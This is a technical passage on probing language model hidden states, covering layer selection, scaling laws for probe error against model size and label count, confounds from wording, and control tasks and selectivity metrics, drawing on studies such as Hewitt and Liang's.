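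Choosing the layer on separate validation data and reporting its accuracy on the test set removes the bias. Choo and colleagues did this for each of the three demands. Wu and Wei gave almost every model the same five candidate layers, at 40%, 60%, 70%, 80% and 100% of its depth, so the larger models did not have more layers to choose from. They chose the layer and penalty again for each random draw of training examples but do not mention a validation set. If they used the test set to choose, the bias would be small, because the chance error of an AUROC near 0.85 on 36,000 independent examples is only about 0.002.

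Fixing the layer in advance can distort a comparison across model sizes. Wu and Wei probed every layer of the seven Qwen2.5 models with 100,000 labels and found the lowest error between 64% and 80% of the way through each model. Probing the last layer instead would have raised the error by 0.084 on the 0.5B model but by only 0.018 on the 72B model, which would have overstated the improvement between those two models by 0.066.

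The best depth also depends on the concept. In Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers, Choo and colleagues found that layer 7 was best for detecting whether a request needs further processing, and layer 16 was best for detecting whether it asks for a change to something. A search that starts at 40% of the depth, as Wu and Wei's does, would have missed layer 7. The safest design tests the same number of candidate layers in each model, spread over its whole depth.

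### Seeds, label counts and the scale of the error

A probe's result depends on which training examples it gets, especially when there are few. Wu and Wei trained each probe on three random draws of training examples, called seeds, and averaged the errors. The choice of test examples adds further uncertainty. Choo and colleagues estimated it by resampling whole scenario families, because eight requests about one situation are not independent. For Llama 3.1 8B, all three demands were predicted correctly for 94.0% of the test requests, with a 95% interval from 92.5% to 95.4%.

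A wide hidden state may need more labels than a narrow one, so Wu and Wei used ten label counts between 32 and a million, each about three times the one before. The learning curve shows whether a probe's error has stopped falling or would fall further with more labels.

Accuracy and AUROC cannot exceed 1, so the same proportional reduction in error looks smaller near the top. Raising AUROC from 0.80 to 0.90 halves the remaining error, and so does raising it from 0.95 to 0.975, but the second increase is four times smaller on a graph of AUROC. On a logarithmic scale of probe error, the two steps have the same length. However, if 1% of the test labels are wrong, even a perfect probe has a measured error of about 0.01, and the curve on this scale will flatten there whatever the larger models represent.

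No scale can help when the task is too easy. Wu and Wei trained their all-layer probe for Qwen2.5-7B on 14 publicly available safety datasets, and on seven of them it reached an AUROC of 0.90 or more with only 32 labels. Such data leave little room for a larger model to do better, which is one reason Wu and Wei built their own datasets.

### Wording that gives the label away

*Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* shows how convincing a probe result can look when each label comes from a different dataset. The study gave Qwen3-14B 250 problems from each of three datasets, one each for deductive, inductive and abductive reasoning (choosing the best explanation). The probe's accuracy on held-out problems rose through the network to 100% at layer 32 of 40, and the three groups formed separate clusters. In a permutation test, which compares the result with those from shuffled labels,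 the probability of getting such a score by chance was below 0.0002.

That test rules out a probe that merely fits noise in 5,120 dimensions, but not one that picks up on differences between datasets. Each type of reasoning came from a different dataset, so a probe that identified the dataset would score exactly as well as one that identified the reasoning. The abductive problems also had two answer choices, while the others had four. Accuracy was still almost perfect without the two-choice problems, which points to further differences in vocabulary and style.

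To remove format from the hidden states, the researchers then used a regression to predict each state from the dataset, the number of answer options and the length of the model's response, and subtracted the prediction. Probe accuracy on the remainder fell to about 33.5%, close to the 33.3% expected by chance.

The drop does not show that the model represents all three types of reasoning alike. Including the dataset in the regression subtracts each dataset's average hidden state, and because each dataset covers one type of reasoning, all three types then have nearly the same average. A logistic regression cannot separate classes with identical averages, so its accuracy would have fallen to chance even if the model had a distinct code for deduction. The paper acknowledges in its limitations that this step may remove real signal, and leaves to future work a milder version that removes only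 option count and response length. The study does show that the 100% accuracy is not evidence about reasoning.

A simple way to detect such problems is to train a classifier on the text alone. A bag-of-words classifier fits a logistic regression to the word counts of each example, ignoring word order. It should use the same training examples and split as the probe. Because it doesn't use hidden states, its score is the same for every model in the comparison, and a probe that does no better provides no evidence about the model. Choo and colleagues trained three such baselines on their 1,600 training requests. On the main test set, word counts got all three demands right for 83.3% of requests. Adding shorter strings of letters raised this to 86.0%, and a small network that turns sentences into vectors reached 84.1%. The probes on the four models scored between 92.5% and 94.8%.

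A classifier using only word counts could therefore match most of the probes' success. To test whether the probes detected more than the words used, Choo and colleagues had language models write and check 220 requests with misleading wording. One request mentions a report titled "Current Stock", which suggests a need to look up live inventory, but the request already includes the number needed. On these requests, the word-count classifier got all three demands right 38.6% of the time, and the probes did so 58.2% to 62.3% of the time. The probes' accuracy fell less than the classifier's, but it still fell by about a third, so they too had relied on wording to some extent.

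Minimal pairs address the problem in the data. The two examples in a pair share all their text except the part that decides the label. One of Wu and Wei's pairs matches the request "tell me which printer turns out passable twenty pound notes at home" with a harmless version that replaces "twenty pound" with "stage money". Both examples have the same topic, length, tone and format, so a probe cannot use these to tell them apart. Their pairs on policy violations keep the content fixed and change only the policy clause beside it, so the probe has to relate the content to the clause.

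The changed words can still be a cue to the label. While language models wrote the pairs of requests, Wu and Wei kept a running count of words that appeared on only one side. By the end, pairs with "never" only in the harmful request outnumbered pairs with it only in the harmless request by 13,896. An editing pass reduced this excess to 7,377. In the statements about facts, the false answer is always the true answer for some other subject, which keeps odd or made-up answers out of the false statements. Even so, a classifier given one statement at a time reached an AUROC of 0.85 on given names and 0.61 on statements that one thing is a subclass of another. The cue was spelling in both cases, and Wu and Wei left both kinds of statement in the test set.

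### How probe error falls with size

Wu and Wei built six datasets of minimal pairs, each with up to a million labeled training examples. The datasets cover the truth of statements, agreement with false claims, violations of a policy, harmful requests, harmful requests inside jailbreak prompts (text written to make a model ignore its rules), and harmful requests hidden in data that an AI agent reads. Wu and Wei compared 20 base models, which have not been trained as assistants.

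The all-layer probe scores a text by its highest smoothed token score. On Qwen2.5-7B, it has 100,352 weights, compared with 3,584 for the last-token probe.

With a million labels, the error of the all-layer probe closely followed a power law in the number of parameters $N$, counted in billions:

$$E(N) = A\,N^{-\alpha}.$$

This is a straight line with slope $-\alpha$ on a log-log plot, and $A$ is the error of a model with 1 billion parameters. For true and false statements on the Qwen2.5 family, the fit gave $A = 0.147$ and $\alpha = 0.216$. The law predicts an error of 0.171 for the smallest model and 0.058 for the largest, close to the measured 0.18 and 0.056. All seven models were within 0.012 of the line. Halving the error would take about 25 times as many parameters.

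Probe error fell with size in all 30 combinations of task and family, but at different rates. On true and false statements, doubling the size multiplied the error by 0.76 in the Qwen3.5 family and by 0.93 in Ministral-3. Within Qwen2.5, the factor was 0.75 for harmful requests and 0.89 for policy violations. Qwen1.5, an older family, had higher error than every other family at a similar size. Comparing models from different families can therefore make the effect of better training data or methods look like an effect of size.

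A slope fitted to only two models is very unreliable. Wu and Wei refitted the law to every set of consecutive Qwen2.5 sizes. Pairs of models gave values of $\alpha$ between −0.08 and 0.57. At the low end, error rose slightly with size, and at the high end it fell almost three times as steeply as across the whole family. Sets of four sizes, which span about a tenfold increase in parameters, gave values between 0.17 and 0.25. Resampling the seeds moved the estimate only between 0.205 and 0.225, so error bars based on seeds alone leave out most of the uncertainty about the slope.

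Neighboring model sizes also have similar errors, so even a crude forecast for the next size can look good. Assuming that the next model would have the same error as the last one gave a forecast within 25% of the measured error in 49% of cases. The size law came that close in 72% of cases, an improvement of 24 points (95% interval 8 to 39).

The type of probe also changes how fast error falls as models grow. For the last-token probe on Qwen2.5, a doubling in size multiplied the error on true and false statements by 0.82 instead of 0.86. With a million labels, the all-layer probe's AUROC was 0.08 higher than the last-token probe's on the 0.5B model, but the two differed by less than 0.005 on the 32B and 72B models. Some of the small model's information about truth evidently lies at other layers or tokens. Part of the rise in last-token accuracy with size therefore reflects where the information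 is located, and using that probe alone would overstate how much more information the large models contain.

### How many labels each model needs

As labels accumulate, the all-layer probe's error falls from chance, 0.5, toward the floor $E(N)$ given by the size law. Wu and Wei tried six common formulas for the share of this distance that $D$ labels cover. The best with only one constant was $D/(D + D_0)$, where $D_0$ is the number of labels that covers half the distance. Fitted separately to each model, $D_0$ fell roughly as one over the square root of the number of parameters, so they replaced it with $B/\sqrt{N}$. This gives the label law:

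$$E(N,D) = E(N) + \bigl(0.5 - E(N)\bigr)\,\frac{B}{B + D\sqrt{N}}.$$

For true and false statements on Qwen2.5, $B$ is about 3,400. The 7B model has 7.62 billion parameters by Wu and Wei's count, and its error floor is 0.095, which is 0.405 below chance. With 10,000 labels, $D\sqrt{N}$ is about 27,600, so the predicted error is above the floor by $3{,}400/(3{,}400 + 27{,}600)$, or 11%, of that distance. This gives an error of $0.095 + 0.11 \times 0.405 = 0.14$. The same calculation gives the errors below.

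| Labels | Predicted error, 0.5B | Predicted error, 7B | Predicted error, 72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.44 | 0.32 | 0.18 |
| 10,000 | 0.28 | 0.14 | 0.08 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.17 | 0.10 | 0.06 |

The gap between the smallest and largest models shrinks from 0.26 to 0.11 as the number of labels grows. Two papers could therefore correctly report quite different benefits of size for the same models if one used 1,000 labels and the other a million. The formula typically deviates from the 70 Qwen2.5 measurements by 0.030 and at most by 0.115, which is about the gap between the smallest and largest models with a million labels.

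The last-token probe improves more gradually than the all-layer probe as labels are added, so Wu and Wei gave its law one more constant. It also does better with few labels. On Qwen2.5-32B, the all-layer probe overtook it at about 9,100 labels. A law fitted only to the five smaller models had predicted 9,300.

The half-way points $D_0$ of the all-layer probe show the effect of size most clearly.

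| Qwen2.5 model | Weights in the all-layer probe | Labels to the half-way point |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 21,504 | 8,177 |
| 1.5B | 43,008 | 2,036 |
| 3B | 73,728 | 975 |
| 7B | 100,352 | 2,132 |
| 14B | 245,760 | 846 |
| 32B | 327,680 | 1,356 |
| 72B | 655,360 | 243 |

The probe grew to 30 times as many weights, while the number of labels it needed fell by a factor of 34, though the 7B and 32B models each needed more labels than the next smaller model. The last-token probe's requirement fell from 1,788 labels to 15, but the 15 is extrapolated from the fitted curve because Wu and Wei trained no probe on fewer than 32 labels.

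The accuracy of the difference-of-means probe depends on the ratio of dimensions to labels, so if the added dimensions had carried no signal, the ninefold increase in width would have required about nine times as many labels to reach the same accuracy. The last-token probe on the 72B model needed roughly a thousandth of that number.

Part of the saving could come from true and false statements lying farther apart in the larger model. With a million labels, the last-token probe's error was about 0.26 on the 0.5B model and 0.06 on the 72B model. If the noise were equal in every dimension, these errors would correspond to class separations of 0.9 and 2.2 standard deviations. A difference-of-means probe would then need about 1,300 labels to get halfway on the 0.5B model and about 1,100 on the 72B model.

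The estimate for the small model is close to the measured 1,788, but the estimate for the large one is about 70 times too high. So greater separation alone can't explain the reduction. A likely explanation is that the 72B model represents the difference along directions in which its hidden states vary strongly. A probe with a penalty uses those directions first, so the remaining thousands of dimensions have little effect on it. This would be a real change in the representation, but a surface cue could lie along one of those directions as easily as truth could.

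Another of Wu and Wei's experiments bears on whether wider hidden states help by supplying more nonlinear functions of the same information. If that were the main effect, replacing the linear probe with a small nonlinear network should recover some of the benefit, since the network can compute such functions itself. They tried networks with one hidden layer of 16, 64 or 256 units on 13 base models. With a million labels, the largest network changed the AUROC by −0.001 on average, with a spread of 0.011 between models. At the layer and token they read, the hidden states seem to contain little information about truth that a small nonlinear probe could use but a linear one could not. The evidence is limited to true and false statements, and a network of 256 units computes far fewer functions than a larger model's thousands of extra dimensions can supply.

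### Width predicts the labels needed as well as parameter count

The label law uses the number of parameters, $N$, but width fits the data almost as well. In the Qwen2.5 family, width grows approximately as $N^{0.44}$, so the two are almost interchangeable on a logarithmic scale. Wu and Wei replaced $N$ with width in the label term and refitted the law to all 200 measurements of the all-layer probe on true and false statements in the five families. The typical deviation was 0.024 with width, 0.023 with $\sqrt{N}$, and 0.033 with no measure of size in that term.

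The number of labels needed therefore depends on some aspect of model size, but this regression does not identify which one. The fitted exponent on width was 0.93, so doubling the width nearly halves the number of labels needed.

The exponent on $N$ also varies between model families. When Wu and Wei fitted it separately for each family, using the all-layer probe on true and false statements, it was 0.64 for Qwen3.5 and 0.11 for Ministral-3. They kept the square root because a single exponent fitted to all five families was 0.47, and forecasts for larger models were about as accurate with the square root as with a free exponent.

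The number of layers is easier to rule out as the sole cause. The all-layer probe reads more layers in larger models, but three pairs of models have the same number of layers and different sizes. With the last-token probe, the larger model of each pair had lower error on all six tasks. With the all-layer probe, the larger model's error was lower on average by as much as the size law predicts. Layer count also predicted the error of a left-out model less accurately, typically missing the log error by 0.295, compared with about 0.22 for either parameter count or width. These pairs cannot be used to separate the effect of parameter count from that of width, because the larger Qwen2.5 model in them is also more than twice as wide. Separating the two requires models of equal width and different size, such as the 14B and 32B Qwen2.5 models.

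Wu and Wei also report that they ran no control tasks, and none of the 59 models they probed had random weights. Their earliest training checkpoint, OLMo-3 7B after 10,000 steps, had already learned a good deal. The unusually careful experiment shows that probe error falls with model size, on data where the words alone reveal much less than usual about the labels. It does not show how much of that fall would occur with meaningless labels or in untrained networks.

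### Summarizing the learning curve in one number

It is worth comparing both the final error of a learning curve and how fast the curve reaches it across models. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) proposed a measure that combines the two. Description length is the total number of bits a sender needs to transmit a dataset's labels to a receiver who already has the hidden states. The better a probe predicts the labels, the fewer bits the sender needs.

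The online version of this measure divides the examples into blocks. The first block of yes-or-no labels costs one bit per label, because there is no probe yet. Sender and receiver then train the same probe on that block and use its predictions to encode the next block. They retrain on both blocks to encode the block after that, and so on:

$$L = n_1 + \sum_{i=1}^{k-1}\ \sum_{j \in \text{block } i+1} -\log_2 p_i(y_j).$$

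Here $n_1$ is the number of labels in the first block, $k$ is the number of blocks, and $p_i(y_j)$ is the probability that the probe trained on the first $i$ blocks assigns to the correct label of example $j$. A probability of 0.7 adds 0.51 bits to the total and a probability of 0.01 adds 6.6 bits, so confident mistakes increase the total much more.

Suppose two models are each probed with 1,000 labels, divided into blocks of 100, 100, 200 and 600. On the smaller model, the average code length per label is 1 bit in the first block, then 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5, for a total of 630 bits. On the larger model, the averages are 1, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.5, for a total of 560 bits. Both probes end at the same loss, so comparing them only at the largest label count would show no difference. The shorter total code length shows that the labels were easier to learn from the larger model.

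Description length also handles extra dimensions better than training accuracy does. If the labels are coin flips, no probe can average less than one bit per label, so the expected total in this example is at least 1,000 bits. A wide probe without a penalty would typically need more bits, because it fits one block perfectly and then assigns high probability to wrong labels in the next.

Wu and Wei report no description lengths. Their constant $B$ serves a similar purpose, since a smaller $B$ means that the curve falls earlier, but it describes the AUROC error and leaves out the floor. Comparing model sizes by description length requires the same blocks in the same order for every model. Related examples should be in the same block, so that a probe can't shorten its code for later blocks by recognizing people or phrases from earlier ones.

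## Control tasks and probe selectivity

A probe can do well on new sentences by memorizing the labels of words it saw in training. If "table" was a noun in nearly every training sentence, a probe that recognizes the word will usually tag it correctly in a new sentence, even if the model does not represent nouns as a category. Extra dimensions let a probe memorize more. A control task measures how much a probe can memorize by replacing the real labels with random ones, with each word keeping the same random label wherever it appears.

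### Attaching random labels to words

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, built control tasks for two grammatical problems. One of them was part-of-speech tagging, in which a probe reads a word's hidden state and assigns one of 45 tags, such as singular noun or past-tense verb. The control version takes five steps:

1. List every distinct word in the corpus.
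2. Draw a random tag for each word, independently of all other words. Hewitt and Liang drew tags in proportion to their real frequencies, so that the control labels were about as unbalanced as the real ones.
3. Give every occurrence of a word that word's tag, whatever the sentence. If "run" draws the adjective tag, it counts as an adjective in both "a morning run" and "they run home".
4. Train a probe of the same design on the same training sentences with these labels, and test it on the same held-out sentences.
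5. Subtract the control accuracy from the real accuracy. The difference is the probe's selectivity.

One word's tag gives no information about another's, so there is no general rule to learn. The probe has to identify the word from the hidden state and output the tag it learned for that word, which it can do only for words in its training data. The highest possible control accuracy is therefore the share of test words that also occurred in training, plus the share that are guessed correctly from the rest. If 95% of the test words occurred in training and guessing gets a tenth of the others right, the ceiling is 95.5%.

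Because words in the training data recur in the held-out data, a probe that has fitted their random labels also labels their new occurrences correctly. Cover's theorem is therefore relevant to held-out accuracy on the control task.

### Results on ELMo in 2019

Hewitt and Liang tested the method on ELMo, an early language model built from recurrent networks, which process text one word at a time. The results below come from ELMo's first layer above the word vectors. The neural probes use one or two hidden layers of 1,000 units to predict a tag.

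| Probe | Real accuracy (%) | Control accuracy (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Two hidden layers | 97.3 | 93.2 | 4.2 |

The three probes predict real part-of-speech tags almost equally well, but the neural probes can also learn nearly any assignment of tags to words. Their 97.3% accuracy on the real tags is therefore weak evidence that ELMo represents parts of speech. Even the linear probe memorized enough words to get 71.2% of the random tags right.

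In the other problem, the probe had to find each word's grammatical parent, such as "dog" for "the" in "the dog barked". The control randomly assigned each word one of three rules: point to itself, to the first word of the sentence, or to the last. A bilinear probe, which scores pairs of words by multiplying their hidden states through a matrix of weights, reached 89.0% on the real task and 82.4% on the control. A probe with one hidden layer reached 92.3% and 93.0%, so its selectivity was −0.7. Selectivity can be negative because learning one of three rules per word may be easier than parsing a sentence. Selectivity therefore depends on the difficulty of both tasks, so it is not comparable between concepts, but it can be compared between models tested on the same concept with the same control.

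Hewitt and Liang also tested ways to make probes memorize less. Dropout, which randomly sets some of a probe's inputs to zero during training, was the most popular method at the time, but it lowered the selectivity of the probe with two hidden layers from 4.2 to 3.4. Shrinking the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised the selectivity of the one-hidden-layer probe from 4.5 to 16.6 and lowered its accuracy on the real task by only 0.1 points. Restricting the linear probe's weight matrix to rank 10, which can also equalize dimension across models, raised its selectivity from 26.0 to 33.0. Training on fewer sentences also raised selectivity on tagging, since a probe needs fewer examples to learn a general rule than to memorize a vocabulary. Comparisons of selectivity across model sizes should therefore use the same number of labels for every model.

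Less selective probes can also make different mistakes. The neural probe often tagged "Systems" in the company name "Environmental Systems Co." as a plural proper noun, while the linear probe made this error much less often. Hewitt and Liang suspect that the neural probe separately detected a proper name and a final "s", then combined them into a category that ELMo had not assigned to the word.

### How a control can reverse a ranking

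Earlier studies had found that ELMo's first layer was better for part-of-speech tagging than its second. Hewitt and Liang repeated the comparison with control tasks. They added an untrained network, made by running ELMo's own word vectors through a recurrent network with random weights. The linear probe gave these results:

| Representation | Real accuracy (%) | Control accuracy (%) | Selectivity |
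|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained network | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 |
| ELMo, first layer | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| ELMo, second layer | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |

The first layer's accuracy is 0.6 points higher, but the second layer's selectivity is 5.4 points higher. Hewitt and Liang attribute this to the first layer being closer to the word vectors, which makes it easier for a probe to identify words. Knowing the word helps greatly in guessing its part of speech, so the first layer's small lead in accuracy could come from word identity alone.

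A probe on ELMo's second layer tags parts of speech only 0.3 points more accurately than a probe on the untrained network, but this small gap may understate what ELMo learned in training. The probe on the untrained network can memorize far more words, so Hewitt and Liang argue that, to reach similar accuracy, a probe on the second layer has to rely on something ELMo learned.

Hewitt and Liang describe the second layer as more selective for every probe they tried, but they report a selectivity of 6.7 for the first layer and 6.2 for the second with the bilinear probe. Higher selectivity also shows only that the second layer's accuracy owes less to memorized words. It does not prove that the second layer represents parts of speech better.

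Comparing two models of different sizes raises the same problem as comparing two layers, and the models also differ in width. If the larger model's accuracy is 2 points higher on the real task and 15 points higher on the control task, easier memorization could account for the whole improvement on the real task.

### Random labels for entities, templates and positions

Recent comparisons of model sizes mostly concern properties of whole statements, such as whether a sentence is true. Because a statement has one label but many words, words are rarely the right unit for random labels. The experimenter needs to assign the labels to some other unit that occurs in many examples.

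For a dataset of statements about entities, the closest equivalent of giving each word a random label is giving each entity one. Suppose a dataset contains 4,000 cities, each in ten different sentences. Each city is randomly assigned "yes" or "no", and all ten of its sentences get that label, whether they are true or false. If eight of each city's sentences go into training and two into the test, the probe can predict the test labels only by recognizing the city. Random labels can also be assigned to templates, such as "The city of [city] is in [country]", or to positions, such as the 40th token of a text, to show how easily the probe can exploit the format of an example or its place in a sequence.

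The number of units determines whether the control can detect an effect of width. A simple model makes this clear. Let there be $N$ units, each with a single hidden state that is the same in every sentence, and let these states scatter randomly and evenly in $d$ dimensions. A least-squares probe is trained on labels of +1 and −1. Its prediction for any unit is a weighted sum of all the labels, in which the unit's own label has a weight of about $\gamma = d/N$. The other labels are random, so together they add noise with variance $\gamma(1-\gamma)$. The probe is right when the unit's own label outweighs the noise, which gives

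$$\text{control accuracy} \approx \Phi\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}}\right) \quad \text{for } \gamma < 1,$$

with $\Phi$ as in the formula for the difference-of-means probe. Once there are as many dimensions as units, the accuracy is 100%.

| Width | 400 units | 4,000 units | 100,000 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 896 | 100% | 70% | 54% |
| 1,536 | 100% | 79% | 55% |
| 3,584 | 100% | 99.8% | 58% |
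| 8,192 | 100% | 100% | 62% |

Even in models that have learned nothing, control accuracy with 4,000 units rises by 30 points from the width of the smallest Qwen2.5 model to that of the largest. With 400 units, every model can memorize all the labels, so control accuracy does not show that the wider models have more room to memorize. Researchers should therefore choose a number of units that keeps control accuracy well above chance and well below its ceiling for the models they compare.

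Real probes will differ from these figures in both directions. Unpenalized logistic regression fits random labels better than least squares does, and by Cover's theorem it could label all 4,000 units correctly with about 2,000 dimensions. But memorizing is harder when hidden states vary from sentence to sentence and spread unevenly over their dimensions, as real ones do, and when the probe penalizes large weights, as most do.

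The random labels also need several independent draws, because a single draw may happen to line up with something the model represents, such as whether a city is a capital. A random yes-or-no label for each of 400 cities agrees with any fixed yes-or-no property on 50% of cities on average, with a standard deviation of 2.5 percentage points. The standard deviation is 11 points for 20 templates, so one lucky draw could make a model appear to memorize templates well.

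The right unit for a control task's random labels is whatever recurs between the real task's training and test sets. In Wu and Wei's truth data, no useful unit recurs, because the test relations are new to the probe and the minimal pairs give every subject both a true and a false statement. An entity control on such data would measure the probe's capacity to memorize, which the probe can't use on the real test, so subtracting it would penalize the probe unfairly. The control would still be worth running, because the rise in its accuracy with model size would show how fast that capacity grows.

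### Shuffled labels and the width effect

Many studies use a similar-looking control in which they shuffle the labels across individual examples, train a probe on the result and check that it fails on held-out data. Hewitt and Liang contrast this with their own method, which assigns labels randomly to words and so leaves a structure for the probe to learn.

Held-out accuracy on shuffled labels stays at chance at any model width, so subtracting this control takes about 50 percentage points off every model's score and leaves the differences between models unchanged. A shuffled control can reveal an error in the evaluation, such as test examples that leaked into the training set, and repeated shuffles show how far scores can stray from chance by luck. It cannot show how much a wider model gains from memorizing.

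Liétard, Abdou and Søgaard (2021), in *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?*, trained small neural probes to predict from the hidden states of two country names whether the countries share a border. The control randomly permuted the labels ten times, and its accuracy was between 0.49 and 0.52 for all six models. Accuracy on the true labels rose from 0.856 for BERT-base (width 768) to 0.873 for BERT-large (width 1,024), and selectivity rose from 0.34 to 0.37. The two increases are the same apart from rounding and noise in the control, so selectivity adds no evidence that the larger model's advantage is independent of its width.

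In *What are They Thinking?*, Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes on models including four sizes of Qwen2.5, from 0.5B to 7B, to detect ambition, investigation, democracy and envy in short passages. They then randomized either the training labels or the text that the model read, and tested the resulting probes on the original test set. Accuracy fell to about 50% at every layer of every model, and they conclude that the probes were not learning the concepts themselves. The result doesn't support that conclusion, because labels randomized per example would give 50% on any balanced test set. The study also found that a probe could succeed using word vectors from before the model had processed them in context. In Llama-3-8B, a probe on the average of these vectors across a passage detected ambition with 87% accuracy.

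*Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) uses a more refined shuffle. Jiang trained small networks to track a running quantity along a sequence, such as how many brackets are open at each point. For the control, Jiang gave each sequence the complete list of labels from another sequence, which preserves any pattern that depends on position alone. For instance, few brackets are open near the start of a sequence, so a probe can beat random guessing by using only the position. On the bracket task, position alone allows an accuracy of 24.2%, compared with 9.1% for guessing at random among the 11 possible depths. The control probes scored between 24.2% and 24.3%, while the real ones reached 100%.

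The control shows that the real probes use more than position. But each shuffled list of labels belongs to a single sequence, and Jiang's probes were tested on sequences that were not in their training data, so memorizing a list could not help them. For comparing widths, the control has the same weakness as shuffling individual labels.

Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, ran both kinds of control. They took hidden states from models that write out their reasoning before answering, copied one state at a time into a run where the model had to answer immediately, and recorded whether the answer became correct. Linear probes predicted this outcome from the state alone, with an average AUROC over 25 tasks of 0.836 for LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.796 for Qwen 2.5 7B. Copying succeeds more often for states from early in the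 reasoning, so a probe could in principle succeed by detecting how far into the reasoning a state occurs.

One control gave the same random label to all states at the same position, such as the 40th token of every text. The same positions recur in the held-out questions, so a probe can solve this task by memorizing positions, as Hewitt and Liang's probes could memorize words. Probes on this control reached an AUROC of 0.615 on LLaMA and 0.599 on Qwen. The other control shuffled the real labels among states at the same position. This kept each position's success rate but removed the labels' connection to particular questions, and the AUROC was 0.552 on LLaMA and 0.532 on Qwen.

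The reasoning texts had at most 400 tokens, far fewer than the 4,096 dimensions of LLaMA's hidden states, so the probe could have memorized every position's label if the states had clearly encoded exact position. An AUROC of 0.615 suggests that these late layers encode position only roughly, or that the penalty prevented the probe from using the position information. Each control probe had the same penalty as the real probe it was compared with, which is the right choice for measuring how much that particular probe could have memorized.

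| Control | What gets a random label | Recurs in the test set? | Can show an effect of width? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ELMo part-of-speech tags | Each word | Yes | Yes |
| Country borders | Each pair of countries | No | No |
| Concept probes on Qwen2.5 | Each passage | No | No |
| Bracket depth | Each whole sequence | No | No |
| Reasoning texts, one label per position | Each position | Yes | Yes |
| Reasoning texts, labels shuffled within a position | Each state | No | No |

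Neither study with recurring units compared different-sized models from the same family, so the table doesn't show how control accuracy grows with width.

### Reading selectivity across model sizes

Selectivity is not the only way to combine the two scores. Liétard and colleagues used a ratio for tasks in which a probe predicts a number, such as a city's latitude:

$$\text{error reduction} = 1 - \frac{\text{error on the real task}}{\text{error on the control task}}.$$

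A value of 0 means the probe does no better on the real task than on the control, and a value of 1 means it makes no errors on the real task. For yes-or-no labels, each error is the share of wrong answers. The table below uses invented numbers to show how the two measures behave for a small and a large model from the same family, with a control whose units recur.

| Invented case | Model | Real accuracy | Control accuracy | Selectivity | Error reduction |
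|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Memorizing grows with size | Small | 80% | 60% | 20 | 50% |
| | Large | 90% | 70% | 20 | 67% |
| B. Memorizing stays the same | Small | 80% | 60% | 20 | 50% |
| | Large | 90% | 60% | 30 | 75% |
| C. Real task near its ceiling | Small | 96% | 70% | 26 | 87% |
| | Large | 98% | 85% | 13 | 87% |
| D. Memorizing gets harder | Small | 85% | 75% | 10 | 40% |
| | Large | 85% | 60% | 25 | 63% |
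| E. Too few units | Small | 90% | 100% | −10 | undefined |
| | Large | 95% | 100% | −5 | undefined |

In case B, both measures rise, and the improvement cannot come from easier memorizing. Case A is harder to judge because the measures disagree. Selectivity shows no gain for the larger model, since memorizing rises by as many points as real accuracy, but error reduction shows a substantial one. Selectivity assumes that the real probe would have got each memorized point anyway. Error reduction assumes that the probe gets some examples right by memorizing and succeeds on the rest with a probability that depends on the concept. In case A, that probability rises from 50% to 67%. Neither assumption is likely to be exactly true, so a claim that the rise survives the control is safest when both measures support it.

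In Case C, the real score is near its ceiling and can rise by at most 4 points, while the control score can still rise by 15, so selectivity halves even though the larger model makes half as many errors. When both models are close to perfect, a drop in selectivity is not evidence that the larger one represents the concept less well. Harder examples or fewer labels would move both scores away from the ceiling.

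In case D, accuracy is the same for both models, but the larger one makes memorizing harder, as ELMo's second layer did. The choice of measure also affects the ELMo comparison. For the linear probe, error reduction is 90.3% on the first layer and 90.2% on the second, so the reversal becomes a tie, while the untrained network is still behind at 84.8%. For the probe with one hidden layer, the second layer remains clearly ahead, at 75% against 63%.

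In Case E, the control has too few units, so the probe memorizes all of them for every model. Selectivity is then real-task accuracy minus 100, which ranks the models exactly as accuracy does. The control therefore gives no information about the effect of width, as also happens when control accuracy stays at chance for every model.

Error reduction has its own weakness when a probe predicts numbers. A control with shuffled targets then has no fixed chance level, because the held-out error of a probe fitted to noise depends on the ratio of dimensions to labels. Liétard and colleagues measured error reduction as a ratio to such a control when they used linear probes to predict city coordinates. It rose from 0.454 in BERT-base to 0.555 in BERT-large, and from 0.398 in RoBERTa-base to 0.466 in RoBERTa-large.

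For a least-squares probe without a penalty, the control error is the variance of the targets divided by $1 - d/n$, where $d$ is the model's width and $n$ is the number of labels. With 2,800 training cities, the control error would be 1.38 times the variance at width 768 and 1.58 times at width 1,024. If the probe's real error were half the variance at both widths, the probe would still appear to improve, because error reduction would rise from 0.64 to 0.68. Liétard and colleagues used a penalized probe, which weakens this effect, but their results contain a related case in which they predicted country populations. GPT-2 had the largest error of all the models there, yet its error reduction was unusually high because its control error was high.

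Studies should therefore report real-task and control-task accuracy separately for every model size, alongside any summary score they prefer. Readers can then see whether real accuracy rises with size while control accuracy stays flat, and whether control accuracy is stuck at chance or at its ceiling.

### Does control accuracy measure the probe or the model?

Hewitt and Liang reasoned that only the probe can learn a control task, since no language model could have learned random tags in advance. *Probing via Prompting* (Li, Cotterell and Sachan, 2022) tested this idea on GPT-2 by repeating the word-level control after resetting all the model's parameters to random values. The paper also used a third kind of probe, which has no separate classifier. This probe is a short sequence of trained vectors, placed before the text, that leads the model itself to produce the label.

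| Probe | Control accuracy, trained GPT-2 | Control accuracy, random GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 48.8% | 35.8% |
| Neural, two layers | 69.6% | 45.7% |
| Trained prefix | 74.5% | 7.7% |

The most common tag made up 6.6% of the control labels, so the prefix learned almost nothing on the random network. Control accuracy differed between the two versions of GPT-2, and Li and colleagues conclude that it depends on the representation as well as the probe. By the usual reading of selectivity, the prefix would be the worst of the three probes, even though it learns the least on a random network.

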